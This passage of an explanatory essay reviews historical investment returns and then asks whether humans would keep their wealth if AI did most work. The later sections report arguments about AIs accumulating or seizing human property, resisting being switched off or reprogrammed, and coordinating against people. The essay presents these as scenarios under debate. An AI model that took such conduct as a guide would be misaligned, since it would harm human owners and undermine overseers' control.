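|---|---|---|---|
| Jordà and colleagues | 16 countries, 1870–2015 | Housing 6.6% a year, shares 4.7%, bonds 2.0%, bills 0.8% | Neither country included |
| Dimson and colleagues | 35 markets, up to 126 years | US shares 6.6% a year, developed markets 5.4%, emerging markets 3.8% | Total loss assumed in Russia in 1917 and China in 1949 |
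| Jorion and Goetzmann | 39 markets, 1921–1996 | Share prices without dividends: US 4.3% a year, median elsewhere 0.8% | Neither country included, but several other failed markets are |
| Anarkulova and colleagues | 39 countries, 1841–2019 | 12.1% chance of a loss over 30 years | Neither counted as developed, but losses during exchange closures elsewhere included |

The yearly figures are compound rates. Dimson and colleagues report the returns for developed and emerging markets in dollars before inflation (8.5% and 6.9%), so the table shows them adjusted for the 38-fold rise in American prices since 1900.

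### Shares, bonds and housing

Shares earned more than bonds or bills in all 21 countries for which Dimson and colleagues have unbroken records. An American who bought shares in 1900 and reinvested every dividend would have multiplied the money's purchasing power 3,296-fold by the end of 2025. Long-term government bonds would have multiplied it 7.5-fold, and bills 1.8-fold.

In the data from Jordà and colleagues, housing and shares both returned about 7% in an average year. Housing had the higher compound return because share prices swung much more, and large swings slow compound growth.

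Jordà and colleagues also find that the return on all these assets together was about twice the rate of economic growth, except around the two world wars. Piketty's condition *r* > *g* therefore held most of the time, but only before subtracting owners' personal taxes and spending.

Shareholders did not always need to own growing industries to earn a good return. Railways made up 63% of the American stock market in 1900 and make up less than 1% today, yet Dimson and colleagues show that railway shares have outperformed the market since 1900. The railways' share of the market shrank largely because companies in new industries joined it. Railway shareholders lost relative position, much as English landowners did, but still earned a good return.

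### Markets that failed

American returns are a poor guide to what investors elsewhere earned. Jorion and Goetzmann found that real share prices grew faster in the United States than in any of the other 38 markets they studied, at 4.3% a year compared with a median of 0.8%. Over 75 years, prices rise 24-fold at the American rate and 1.8-fold at the median rate. The median is sensitive to the details of the data. An earlier version of the study, *A Century of Global Stock Markets* (Goetzmann and Jorion, 1997), put it at about 1.5%.

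Because these figures leave out dividends, they also show what happened to the capital of a rentier who spent all his dividends. In the typical country, the capital's purchasing power rose slightly but fell behind wages that grew by 1 or 2% a year.

Some owners did even worse than these figures show. The series for Hungary and Poland stop when their exchanges closed during the Second World War, so those countries' average returns leave out the final loss. Russian shareholders had lost everything before the data begin in 1921.

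CFA Institute's *What Price Risk?* recounts that Dimson, Marsh and Staunton had also faced criticism for leaving failed markets out of their early work. They now assume that Russian investors lost everything in 1917 and Chinese investors in 1949, and they bring both countries back into their world index when their markets reopened in the early 1990s. Adding these two countries and Austria in 2013 lowered the real return on the world bond index since 1900 from 1.75% to 1.70% a year, which reduces the final value by about 5% over 113 years.

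The damage is much larger in countries classed as emerging markets. A dollar invested in emerging-market bonds in 1900, with interest reinvested, grew to $26 by 2025, but that $26 bought about a third less than the dollar had in 1900. Most of the shortfall in emerging-market shares also came from the 1940s. Shares in Japan, then an emerging market, lost 98% of their value between 1945 and 1949, according to BloombergQuint's *Blame WWII, But Emerging Markets Have Underperformed Since 1900*, which cites an earlier edition of the yearbook. Since 1960, emerging-market shares have earned more than those of developed countries.

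### Ten countries, two of them wiped out

An average can hide total losses because the surviving investments keep growing. Suppose an investor divides £100,000 equally among ten countries. Revolutions destroy two of the holdings, and the other eight grow by 5% a year for 50 years. The surviving £80,000 becomes about £917,000, compared with £1,147,000 if all ten had survived. The yearly return on the whole portfolio falls only from 5% to about 4.5%:

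(0.8 × 1.05⁵⁰)^(1/50) − 1 ≈ 4.5%

Someone who later studies only the eight surviving markets will measure a return of 5%. Survivorship bias therefore raises the average here by just half a percentage point, but it completely hides the risk that a market won't survive.

Suppose ten people each put £10,000 into a different one of these countries. Together they also end up with £917,000, so their average return matches the diversified investor's, but eight of them have about £115,000 each and two have nothing. Someone who could invest in only one country, and did not know which would fail, had a one-in-five chance of losing everything.

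Even the diversified investor keeps his losses small only if he reinvests. If he spends the full 5% every year, losing two holdings permanently cuts his income from £5,000 to £4,000.

### The chance of a loss over 30 years

The United States has had only four separate 30-year periods since 1900, which is too few to estimate how often a long-term investor loses. Anarkulova and colleagues therefore combined about 2,700 years of returns from 39 countries. They simulated 30-year returns by drawing long runs of consecutive months from the record of a randomly chosen country and joining them together.

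Countries were selected using measures of development available at the time, to avoid choosing them by their later success. Before 1948, a country counted as developed once less than half its workforce was in farming. After that, it had to belong to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, or its predecessor. Russia in 1917 and China in 1949 were far too agricultural to qualify. The sample does include periods when war, revolution or a banking crisis closed an exchange, and it counts investors' full losses from each closure.

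In the simulations, an investor who puts $1 into domestic shares has a 5% chance of ending with less than $0.47 after inflation and a 5% chance of ending with more than $23.30. The chance of losing purchasing power is 12.1%, compared with 1.2% when the same method uses only American data. Japan had the world's largest stock market at the end of 1989, and its shares lost 21% after inflation over the next 30 years.

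Wars and financial crises affect several countries at once, so the 2,700 years of returns are not fully independent evidence. The 12.1% estimate is still more useful than the American one for an investor who doesn't know which country will do well.

The same economists compared shares with other assets in *The Long-Horizon Returns of Stocks, Bonds, and Bills* (2021), using slightly different data from 38 countries. They put the chance of losing money after inflation over 30 years at 12.6% for domestic shares, 26.8% for government bonds and 36.9% for bills. Waiting longer helped shareholders a great deal but hardly helped holders of bonds or bills, because inflation could keep eroding their wealth for decades.

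Foreign shares were much safer, with a 4.1% chance of loss. But that chance rose to 12.8% in simulations where domestic shares made a loss, and the chance of a loss on bonds rose to 61%. Spreading a fortune across shares and bonds in one country therefore protected an owner less than the separate risks suggest.

The chance of a loss on domestic shares also depended on the price at the time of purchase. It was 16.2% when dividends were below 2% of the share price and 7.3% when they were above 6%.

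### Property at Oxford and Cambridge

Real landlords seem to have earned much less than the 6.6% return on housing. *The Rate of Return on Real Estate* (Chambers, Spaenjers and Steiner, 2021) is based on the actual rents, costs and sale prices of properties that four Oxford and Cambridge colleges owned between 1901 and 1983. For example, King's College, Cambridge, received £152 in rent from a Devon farm in 1926 and spent about £19 on it. The college sold the farm the next year for £2,552, so the rent was 6.0% of the sale price before costs and 5.2% after.

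House price indices can overstate what owners gain because new houses are often better than old ones. If the average price rises because new houses have bathrooms and central heating, someone who owns an old house doesn't receive that increase. Indices of average rents have the same problem. Chambers and colleagues avoided it by following the same properties from year to year. They also used the rent tenants paid instead of the rent in the contract.

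| | Yearly growth in real rents | Share of rent spent on costs | Yearly real return after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farms | 0.3% | 29% | 4.5% |
| Commercial property | −0.3% | 19% | Between the other two |
| Housing | −1.0% | 32% | 2.3% |

The total return combines the change in price with the income after costs. For college housing, real prices fell by 0.7% a year and net income was 3.0% of the value, so the return was 0.993 × 1.03 − 1, or 2.3% a year. Jordà and colleagues had estimated 4.7% for British housing over the same years. Over 82 years, an investment grows about 43-fold at 4.7% but only about sixfold at 2.3%.

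The colleges' housing returns are also partly estimated, because Chambers and colleagues observed too few sales to calculate price changes every year. They took the yearly ups and downs from an existing index and used their own data to correct its long-term trend. The period they studied includes decades of rent control and ends before most of the recent house price boom. But they cite similar work on Paris and Amsterdam, which found returns 1.4 and 2.2 percentage points below those of Jordà and colleagues, so the difference is probably not peculiar to the four colleges.

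Farmland did surprisingly well, given how many English landowners had sold it. An owner who sold a farm around 1920 and bought War Loan gained for the next 20 years, but if he kept the bonds until 1983, he almost certainly ended up much poorer than if he had kept the farm.

The colleges had professional agents and advice from former students in finance, and as charities they paid no income tax on their rents. Even so, a property's net income had a more than one in five chance of falling by at least 10% in a given year. A college with hundreds of properties could absorb such falls far more easily than a widow who lived on the rent from two houses.

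### Why owners earned less than the indices

Published returns assume that the investor reinvests everything. If the American investor of 1900 had spent 4% of his wealth each year, his capital would have grown about 19-fold by 2025 instead of 3,296-fold. Even in the most successful large market of the century, another 1% a year in fees and taxes would have reduced that growth to about fivefold, less than the roughly eightfold rise in real income per American.

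Spending also makes a loss far more likely. In simulations by Anarkulova and colleagues, the median investor in domestic shares turned $1 into $4.06 over 30 years. An owner who spends 4% of the portfolio each year ends up with 29% of what reinvesting everything would have produced, so the median falls to $1.19. Based on the spread of their results, the chance of ending with less real capital than at the start rises from 12.6% to roughly 44%.

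Taxes and fees reduce how much of the return an owner can spend. Suppose an owner earns 5.4% a year, the return on developed-market shares, including 4 points from dividends. A 30% tax on the dividends takes 1.2 points, fees and dealing costs take 0.7, and a 40% inheritance tax every 30 years takes the equivalent of another 1.7 a year. The owner can then spend 1.8% a year without reducing the capital. The Parisian heir described earlier spent about 3.5% a year before 1914 while her fortune kept growing.

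An owner with regular bills may also have to sell after prices have fallen. Dimson and colleagues report that shares and bonds have each lost more than 70% after inflation on several occasions. After a 70% loss, someone who spends £40,000 a year from £1 million would be taking 13% of what was left, and without a recovery the money would run out in under eight years. A mix of 60% shares and 40% bonds never fell by more than half, but a fall of half would still raise the owner's annual spending from 4% to 8% of the remaining money.

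Most owners also kept much of their money in their own country. Global Financial Data, a company that sells historical price data, calculates that a French bond investor who reinvested the interest still lost about 94% of their purchasing power between 1882 and 1982. An American bond investor's money grew 2.7-fold over the same century. Diversifying was harder than it is today. Investment trusts had offered small savers a spread of foreign securities since 1868, but the first index fund for ordinary investors opened only in 1976.

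People who bought foreign assets could not always keep them through a war. In 1940 and 1941 the British government forced residents to sell it many of their American shares to raise dollars for war supplies. It paid the market price in pounds, but the owners missed the American boom that followed, and exchange controls made it expensive to buy back in. The United States seized German-owned property in both world wars. In 1936 Germany made it punishable by death for its citizens to keep wealth abroad illegally.

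Because of such rules, the 4.1% chance of loss on foreign shares looks too low. In Germany, Italy, Japan and Austria, the calculated value of a foreign portfolio in local money roughly quadrupled or more in a single month around currency reforms, but many residents could not legally have owned those shares.

The return on an asset also goes to whoever owns it at the time. When Korean landlords sold their compensation bonds for a fraction of their face value, the buyers made the profit. A family that sells shares after a 70% fall takes the loss and the buyer gains from the recovery, but the index treats their holdings as one continuous investment. Diversified capital survived the twentieth century much better than particular owners did, partly because so much of it changed hands.

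## Would human owners' share of an AI economy shrink if property stayed secure?

If AI did nearly all the work, no war or revolution broke out, and courts enforced every property right, human owners' share of wealth could shrink only through dilution. Their wealth would have to grow more slowly than other wealth. Whether the law would keep protecting people who contribute nothing is a separate question.

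When a person makes a new fortune, older families' share of wealth shrinks, but the total human share does not change. That share can fall only if AI systems, or companies and funds that no human controls, come to own wealth.

### Millidge's argument from the aristocracy

In 2024 the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that people would probably lose most of their share even if they started with all the capital. Landowning aristocrats entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and control of the government. Within one or two centuries they were of minor importance at best, and in some countries this happened without any violence.

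One reason he gives is that capital changes form. Owning shares in today's companies may not lead to owning future computing power, just as owning an estate did not automatically lead to owning a factory. British landowners are a good example, since they still held farmland as growth moved to industry.

Millidge doubts that any owner can hold a little of everything, because in a period of rapid change most growth comes from new firms that outsiders can't yet buy. Many early industrialists started with a small loan and reinvested their profits, so they never needed a landowner's money.

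Broad investors have done better than he suggests. American railway shares did well even as railways shrank to a tiny part of the market. As a group, the largest American fortunes also kept their share of national wealth, though many belonged to founders rather than passive investors.

Millidge also expects owners to lose value to whoever uses their capital. A landlord knew roughly what a field would yield, so he could set a rent that took nearly all of the tenant's surplus. He could not tell what a factory would earn on the same site, so the industrialist kept what it earned above the rent. Irish landlords lost value to middlemen in a similar way, but London landlords recovered much of their lost value when their building leases ended.

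Finally, managers know more about a business than its shareholders do, and AI managers would know far more and work faster, so control could pass to them well before ownership did. The history of agents who managed property for its owners only partly supports this, because Caribbean estates produced about as much sugar under agents as under their owners. However, the estate owners could check on their agents by counting barrels, and people who can't understand what an AI-run company makes would have no similar way to check on its managers.

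### What a small leak adds up to

Millidge points out that even tiny losses compound. If 1% of human-owned capital passes to AI owners in each round of investment, people keep 0.99ⁿ of their original share after *n* rounds, or about half after 69 rounds.

The number of years that 69 rounds take depends on the length of a round, which Millidge expects faster growth to shorten. If a round is the time the economy takes to double, 69 rounds last about 2,400 years at 2% annual growth and 180 years at 30%.

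The human share of wealth declines more slowly if humans lose only part of their new wealth and none of what they already own. If the economy grows by 30% a year and a tenth of the growth on human-owned capital goes to AI owners, human wealth grows by 27% a year. The table shows how long the human share takes to halve at different rates of loss.

| Share of growth that leaks | Economy grows 2% a year | Economy grows 30% a year |
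|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3,500 years | 300 years |
| 10% | 350 years | 30 years |
| 50% | 70 years | 6 years |

Millidge guesses that existing owners capture less than half of new value today. If that share carried over, the AI economy would fall in the bottom row. But nearly all the rest now goes to other people, so today's share is weak evidence of how much would go to AI.

### How AI could come to own wealth

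The law currently treats AI systems as property, so if an AI does the work of an industrialist, the profit belongs to the AI's owner. As long as people own every AI and the AIs reliably serve them, the human share of the economy stays at 100% however fast the economy changes. Aristocrats did not own the industrialists and workers, who kept what they earned and could buy property with it.

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has proposed that governments let sufficiently sophisticated AI systems own property. Wealth could also leave human control without a change in the law. Barnett gives the example of an AI that serves a billionaire and, after he dies, keeps pursuing what it takes to be his wishes. Such an AI would be like the trustee of a perpetual endowment, except that it would never retire.

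To build wealth, an AI with property rights would still need to earn more than it cost to run. People can copy software cheaply, so competition might push an AI's pay down to the price of the computing power it uses, leaving nothing to save. Barnett thinks AI workers could earn more than that at first, while labour is still scarce, or for longer if regulation limits the number of copies.

AIs with a small share of capital could come to own a large share if they spent less of their wealth than people do. If AIs start with 1% of all capital, everyone earns a 30% annual return, and people spend 3% of their wealth a year while AIs spend nothing, AIs own half of all capital after about 200 years. If AIs start with no capital and no capital passes to them from people, their share stays at zero.

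### Why old fortunes might stop breaking up

In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Trammell and the podcast host Patel expect old fortunes to become more secure. They assume that people will own the AI systems and ask which people will own them.

So far, machines have needed workers. A third hammer adds little for someone with two hands, so when the rich accumulate capital, its return falls and wages rise, which limits inequality. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States. Once robots can do every job, adding more of them will be useful even without more workers, so this limit on inequality will disappear. Capital's share of income in rich countries, historically 20 to 40%, would then approach 100%.

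New companies break up old fortunes today partly because founders and early employees keep much of the growth. When AI does the founder's job, that share goes to the AI's owner. The owner can also leave the AI to heirs, which a human founder can't do with talent. A family that spent its fortune could never earn it back, and wealth would increasingly belong to those who started richest, saved most, took enough risk to grow without going bust, and bound their heirs to do the same.

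This would remove one of the main historical causes of dilution. Zheng estimates that new entrants account for most of the rise in the top 400's share of American wealth since 1986. The AI researcher Paul Christiano notes that the distribution of wealth a thousand years ago had little predictable effect on today's world, but he thinks the distribution soon after human-level AI arrives may matter for a very long time.

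Most people in this world could not live securely off what they own. The Gini coefficient runs from 0 (perfect equality) to 1 (one person has everything). In the United States, it is 0.42 for income, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for shareholdings. In 2022, 42% of Americans owned no shares. The poorest half hold about half of their wealth in housing, and Trammell and Patel think an ordinary house would gain little value from automation. Humans could therefore own the whole economy while many of them had almost nothing to live on.

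Millidge argues that small investors may also miss the fastest growth. Trammell and Patel report that private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. But large investors can buy into private firms, so this shifts wealth between people and does not by itself reduce the human share.

The two arguments conflict less than they seem to, because the outcome depends on whether AIs can own wealth. If people own the AIs, newcomers to wealth largely disappear and the richest families pull ahead, but if AIs can own wealth, they would be the newcomers.

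### Would labour's share really fall to zero?

Wages affect how much existing owners' shares are diluted, because people who earn them can save and buy new capital. The economist Brian Albrecht argues in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Economic Forces, 2026) that capital's share of income can rise without reaching 100%. It would reach 100% only if machines could replace people perfectly in every task or capital kept growing without limit.

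Unlimited growth requires each new machine to earn more than its yearly loss of value plus the return savers demand, however many machines there already are. Albrecht thinks AI hardware could lose 30% of its value a year, mainly because better models make it obsolete. If savers also want 3%, each new machine must earn more than 33% of its value a year. If returns fall below that, accumulation stops, perhaps with capital taking 70 or 80% of income. Albrecht reports that the policy researcher Séb Krier reached much the same conclusion.

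Obsolescence also makes it harder to live off capital without working. A machine that loses 30% of its value each year is worth about half as much after two years, so an owner who spends all the rent from it soon has very little left.

People may also keep paying for things they want from other people, such as live concerts. Trammell takes up this objection in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). He imagines someone whose satisfaction is

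*u* = 10(1 − e^(−*K*)) + (1 − e^(−*L*)),

where *K* is the quantity of machine-made goods and *L* the quantity of human-made ones. Human-made goods can never provide more than a tenth of the satisfaction that machine-made goods can. But each extra machine-made good adds less than the last, so its price falls. With *L* fixed at 1, the share of spending that goes to human labour is 9% when *K* is 1, 52% when *K* is 5, and 99% when *K* is 10.

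Trammell still expects labour's share to approach zero eventually, though he thinks wages could rise. Minerals and natural beaches will stay scarce too. Rival countries may spend ever more on robot armies, because each side needs more than the other. Concerts also take time, which people may prefer to spend on far better machine-made entertainment. The American arts, entertainment and recreation sector makes up only 1.1% of GDP today, and its wages make up less than 0.6%.

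He says these arguments vary in rigour, and nobody can test them yet. Albrecht's objection is strongest for the decades when people still work, because savings from wages could replace some of the lost wealth.

### Taxes and models of ownership

Trammell and Patel conclude that only a global, progressive tax on capital could stop inequality from becoming extreme. Albrecht replies that such a tax would hurt workers as long as people still work. If savers require a 5% return after tax, a 30% tax on capital income means that investments must earn about 7.1% before tax. Firms then invest less, and wages fall. Crediting the economist Basil Halperin, he adds that governments could tax consumption or land instead.

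In a note added in January 2026, Trammell and Patel accept that a flat consumption tax, paid out equally to everyone, would not discourage saving in a simple model, but say it would still let ownership concentrate. They also explain that a capital tax would need international agreement, because an investor with equal holdings in two countries can send all new investment to the one with lower taxes. At a 5% return, the lower-tax country would have twice as much of the investor's capital as the other after about a decade. At a 100% return, this would take a year or less. West Germany's postwar levy worked while governments strictly limited moving money abroad, which is consistent with the concern that capital would otherwise leave.

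In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) consider a later stage in which autonomous AI systems use a growing share of resources for their own purposes. A tax on human consumption would then leave most of the economy untaxed. They treat AI-held capital like a forest, which people can harvest now or leave to grow. In a simple version of the problem, the best tax rate on that capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, usually put at around 4% a year.

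In the earlier example, where the economy grows by 30% and human wealth by 27%, a 4% yearly tax on AI-owned capital would keep the human share from falling towards zero. The share would settle at about 57% if people reinvested all the revenue, and at 25% if they spent it all. However, people would have to be able to collect the tax.

*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) models a country where ownership shifts to foreigners rather than to AIs. The country pays foreign owners about an eighth of its output to use their AI, and they invest part of their income there. They end up with around 70% of the country's capital, or nearly all of it if the payments rise with automation. A wealth tax on the country's own residents can't reach these owners, though a tax on the payments can. The simulation depends on many assumptions, but it shows how outsiders who receive steady payments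 can gradually buy a country's capital without anyone breaking the law.

Automation could expand without workers' savings, much as the industrialists grew without landowners' money. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) works out when income from machines and AI would be enough to finance further automation. After that point, wage earners can no longer gain a share of the economy by being needed as lenders. If AIs owned enough of the capital, the same could become true of human investors.

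### Growing richer with a smaller share

Barnett accepts that the human share may fall a lot but denies that this would make people poor. He argues that most of the wealth of the Industrial Revolution was newly created rather than taken from aristocrats. Many of them invested in industry and did well, and others lived comfortably while their class lost its rank. He also thinks that sophisticated AIs may deserve a share of the future, so a peaceful decline in human influence would not necessarily be bad.

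The arithmetic supports him on living standards. If human wealth grows by 27% a year, it grows 1,300-fold in 30 years, while the economy grows 2,600-fold. The human share halves, but people together own far more than they did.

British peers fit this pattern only partly. The typical peer seems to have stayed rich, but peers' average wealth fell for decades after adjusting for inflation, so they lost purchasing power as well as relative position. War and taxation explain much of that fall, and both are excluded here by the assumption of secure property and peace.

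The 1,300-fold gain is also for all human owners combined. Someone who owns no capital gets any of it only through wages, gifts or public payments.

### When AI bids up land and energy

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) warns that AI systems and the companies they run may compete with people for land, energy and raw materials. Basic needs could then become harder to afford even as average wealth rises.

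An owner's share of total wealth largely determines how much he can buy of anything in fixed supply. If land prices rise with the economy at 30% a year and human wealth grows at 27%, that wealth will buy half as much land after 30 years. Barnett's distinction between losing rank and becoming poor therefore doesn't hold for land.

People with slower-growing incomes would feel this much sooner. Suppose someone spends a tenth of their income on food and energy. If their income rises by 10% a year and food and energy prices rise by 30% a year, the same purchases will take all of their income after about 14 years. An official price index might not show the problem if most other goods were getting cheaper.

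Natural resources earn only about 5% of global income, and Trammell and Patel see few signs of that share rising soon. They expect it to approach 100% only if robot factories and solar panels fill the world. Resource prices could still rise quickly. If the economy grows by 30% a year and the resource share stays at 5%, total payments for resources also grow by 30% a year, and so does the price unless the supply expands.

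Supply has often expanded, as when American grain made bread cheaper in Victorian Britain. AI could similarly make energy more plentiful by building power stations, but adding land where people want to live would be harder. An ordinary house may be a poor way to invest in automation, but it would protect its owner from rising rents.

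## Would the property of people who contribute nothing be respected?

The previous calculations assumed that courts would keep enforcing every property right. Without that assumption, people who live on assets without working depend on whoever has the power to take those assets, which could be AI systems, an elected government, or a few people who control the AIs.

### Why AIs might leave human wealth alone

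Guive Assadi argues in *The case for AI property rights* that AIs would not seize human wealth if they owned property too. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, the company Barnett co-founded. He wants AIs with lasting goals of their own to be able to earn wages, sign contracts and own land, shares and bonds. In his view, even if people lived entirely off their assets, an AI would not rob them because it could be robbed next, once newer systems made it obsolete.

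Assadi compares people who contribute nothing with Alaskans. Property in Alaska not owned by the federal government is worth about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution and take it, which would give every other American about $3,000. He thinks they refrain mainly because such a seizure would make all property less secure, so people would work and invest less. His evidence is the collapse of Russian output under war communism. But Alaskans also work, vote and have relatives in other states, so the comparison doesn't show whether the fear of further seizures would be enough on its own to protect property.

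The strength of that fear depends partly on how much people own. Suppose AIs own 90% of all wealth and people own 10%. Taking that 10% would raise the AIs' income by 11%. If they discount future income at 5% a year, the seizure stops being worthwhile once it adds about 0.6 percentage points to their yearly risk of losing everything. If people owned half of all wealth, the threshold would be 5 points, so on this reasoning human property is safest when people own a small share of the total.

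A drawback of Assadi's proposal is that people would no longer own the AIs themselves, so the AIs could save their wages and reduce the human share of property. He expects AIs to end up with most property in any case.

He accepts that the argument fails if one AI becomes so powerful that it needs nobody else. In January 2026 he put the chance of a software intelligence explosion, in which AIs improve their own software ever faster, at 5 to 10%. The argument would also fail if AIs coordinated so well that they acted as one. He doubts this, because even perfectly rational parties can hide information from each other and struggle to bind their future selves.

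Assadi adds that very unequal organisations already respect each other's property. For example, Amazon does not rob a man selling ice cream on the beach. However, a government stronger than either would punish Amazon if it did. AIs that had become stronger than human governments would have to enforce the rules against themselves.

### Could AIs take only from the unproductive?

In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, host Daniel Filan objects that AIs could instead protect the property of everyone who does useful work and take from everyone who does none. Workers would still have reason to produce, because only people who produced nothing would lose their property.

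Assadi answers that weaker AIs that are useful today will also become obsolete while still owning what they have saved, which will put them in the same position as people. Any AI that expects this has a reason to oppose a rule that useless owners lose everything. The most advanced AIs might never become obsolete, but they may still employ weaker ones, who could strike or demand higher wages if they felt threatened.

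Filan points out that the strongest AIs could destroy the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the same computers. Assadi replies that the weaker AIs could wreck the computers first, and that small, cheap models may always be better for simple, repetitive work.

The answer also relies on AI continuing to improve. If everyone knew which generation of AI would be the last, that generation would have no successors to fear, and so no reason to spare people. The generation before it could expect no mercy from it, however well it had treated people, so it would have no reason to spare them either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier generation. Uncertainty about when progress will end weakens this problem, and Assadi thinks changing fashions could make some AIs obsolete even after the science is finished. But AIs have less to fear if their owners can upgrade them instead of replacing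 them, and Filan suspects that AIs will be much easier to upgrade than people.

The historical evidence supports Filan more than Assadi on this point. Japan, Taiwan and South Korea took land from landlords for less than it was worth, and all three economies then grew very fast. French districts that sold more church land later had higher wheat yields. The United States took most Native American land while its other citizens' property stayed secure. War communism was different because the Bolsheviks also took grain from peasants who were working.

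A single seizure could still set off others. AXRP's host imagines that each AI has a 0.5% chance of taking some human property, and that once one does, the rest have less reason to hold back. With 100 such AIs acting independently, the chance that at least one would take property is 39%. Assadi shares this concern but thinks AIs might police each other. He puts the risk of outcomes such as human extinction or slavery at roughly 5 to 10% if governments adopt his proposal, and perhaps twice that if they don't.

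### Peace through trade

The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein also want AIs to have property, but for a different reason. They argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that current law traps people and advanced AIs in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off at peace. A company that owns an AI with the wrong goals will want to switch it off or reprogram it, and the AI can pursue its goals only if it stops the company.

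A treaty would not solve this, because if one side destroyed the other, the destroyed side could not sue. Salib and Goldstein instead want AIs to be able to make ordinary contracts, own property and sue for damages. People might supply computing power, for example, in return for a cancer treatment. Each deal is small enough for a court to enforce and makes both sides richer. After many deals, future trade becomes worth more than anything either side could gain by attacking.

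This works only while people have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein think that could last longer than many expect, because of comparative advantage. Suppose an AI earns $1,000 an hour from research and could do a cleaning job in half an hour, while a person would need two hours. The AI would lose $500 by doing the job itself, so it could pay the person up to $250 an hour. But if it can run another copy of itself for $2 an hour, the job costs only $1, and the person can earn at most 50 cents an hour.

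Rentiers are in a weaker position than workers because an AI that kills a landlord can keep the land, whereas one that kills a worker loses the work. Salib and Goldstein's argument therefore applies much better to people who trade their labour or skills than to people who only collect rent. Assadi's argument is the one meant to cover rentiers.

### Conquest and the sceptics

Many writers on AI risk think both arguments rely far too much on law. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz responds to Trammell and Patel's forecast that inherited fortunes will last through the AI age. He thinks it unwise to expect today's property rights to survive the arrival of superintelligence. If AIs could own property, he would expect them to end up with nearly all the capital. If people were still too rich after that, the AIs might agree to take human property while respecting each other's.

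He quotes several people who agree. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superhuman AI for over twenty years, compares a legal title to writing "I OWN YOU" in crayon on a card and waving it at the sea. Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, says property has not survived changes of this size before. Jan Kulveit, who studies how people could gradually lose influence to AI, mocks the belief that shares in AI companies will always be valuable, calling it a way of coping.

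Habryka's claim is too broad. English landowners kept their legal titles throughout the Industrial Revolution, while Russian owners could lose everything in eight months. But power changed hands much more suddenly in Russia, which still helps the sceptics, because their scenario is a sudden change in who holds power.

Assadi replies that even conquerors rarely took everything. Some Indian royal houses kept their lands under British rule, and neither the Mongols nor the Spanish seized all the property of the peoples they conquered. In the AXRP interview, he says the Mongols considered killing the Chinese and turning their fields into pasture, until an adviser, Yelü Chucai, persuaded them to tax the farmers instead.

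That story supports the sceptics at least as well, since the farmers survived because their work was worth taxing. Conquerors who wanted land without its people often behaved worse. Assadi accepts that the British colonisation of Tasmania is the most plausible case where taking everything made sense for the conquerors. He attributes this to the huge gap in technology and the lack of a shared legal system, and thinks AIs that develop gradually within human law would behave differently.

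The Cherokees are a harder case for Assadi. They had adopted American-style farming and government, and had treaties with the United States. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia had no authority over their land. The federal government forced them out anyway. He argues that this was a mistake even from a selfish point of view, because it gave other tribes less reason to trust American promises. But the settlers kept the land, and most of the harm fell on later governments, soldiers and other tribes.

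In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) also thinks the closest precedent for the worst outcome is what colonialism did to indigenous societies. He is more worried about the people who control AI than about AI itself. He expects that once machines can work, produce ideas and fight, elites will have no incentive to support a basic income. He compares this with the samurai, who lost their position once peasant conscripts with modern rifles could defeat them. He calls the scenario a tail risk, unlikely but catastrophic.

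### Losing property without a seizure

People could also lose their property through taxes that apply equally to everyone. Land taxes appeal to economists because nobody can move land abroad. But if AI companies bid up the price of land, the tax on an ordinary home rises too.

As with food and energy, land taxes could grow faster than the owner's income. If the tax again grows 30% a year and income 10%, a tax that starts at 4% of income would take all of it after about 19 years. Owning a house protects someone from rising rents but not from rising land taxes. Many Native American families similarly lost plots they legally owned because of unpaid taxes.

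A government could prevent this by exempting a modest home for each person, or by sharing the revenue equally. People would need enough political influence to get such a rule and keep it.

### Governments that no longer need their citizens

Human governments could become a threat even if AIs remained obedient. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) summarises an argument by Kulveit and colleagues that governments respond to citizens partly because they need their support and work. If AI did most of the work and paid most of the taxes, governments could ignore their citizens.

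Irwin and colleagues compare this with countries that live on oil revenue. The governments of Saudi Arabia and Oman have spent heavily on public jobs, subsidies and health care, which shows that a state can support citizens whose taxes it does not need. Irwin and colleagues say that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, but this is wrong for the latter two.

But Saudi citizens have little control over that support. In 2011, as uprisings spread through the Arab world, the king announced about $130 billion in extra spending on housing, jobs and other benefits. In 2020, when oil revenue collapsed, the government tripled its value-added tax to 15% and suspended a cost-of-living allowance. The 2011 spending suggests that the threat of revolt gave citizens a lot of influence. That threat would be much weaker if governments had AI police and soldiers.

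The European record supports the same conclusion. If Scheve and Stasavage are right that governments taxed the rich heavily because they had conscripted the poor, a government with robot soldiers would have less reason to impose such taxes. Voting might still protect people who contribute nothing. Retired people do no paid work, yet democracies spend a great deal on them, partly because they vote and partly because workers expect to retire. But votes protect people only while soldiers, police and officials obey elected governments.

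Mowshowitz concludes that once people without capital have no leverage, any support they receive is charity, whether from the state or private donors. He also expects this support to cost little compared with total wealth.

### A share of the capital or a tax-funded income

Governments that wanted to support everyone could give people capital, or tax the owners of capital and pay out the revenue. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) compares the two policies.

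In their model, production needs machines and instructions for running them. Once AI can supply all the instructions, software becomes abundant, and the supply of machines, including computers and robots, limits how much can be produced. The owners of the machines then receive nearly all income. A tax on AI software would therefore raise a shrinking share of income, which is a problem for Irwin and colleagues' proposal to tax tokens, the small units of text that AI models process.

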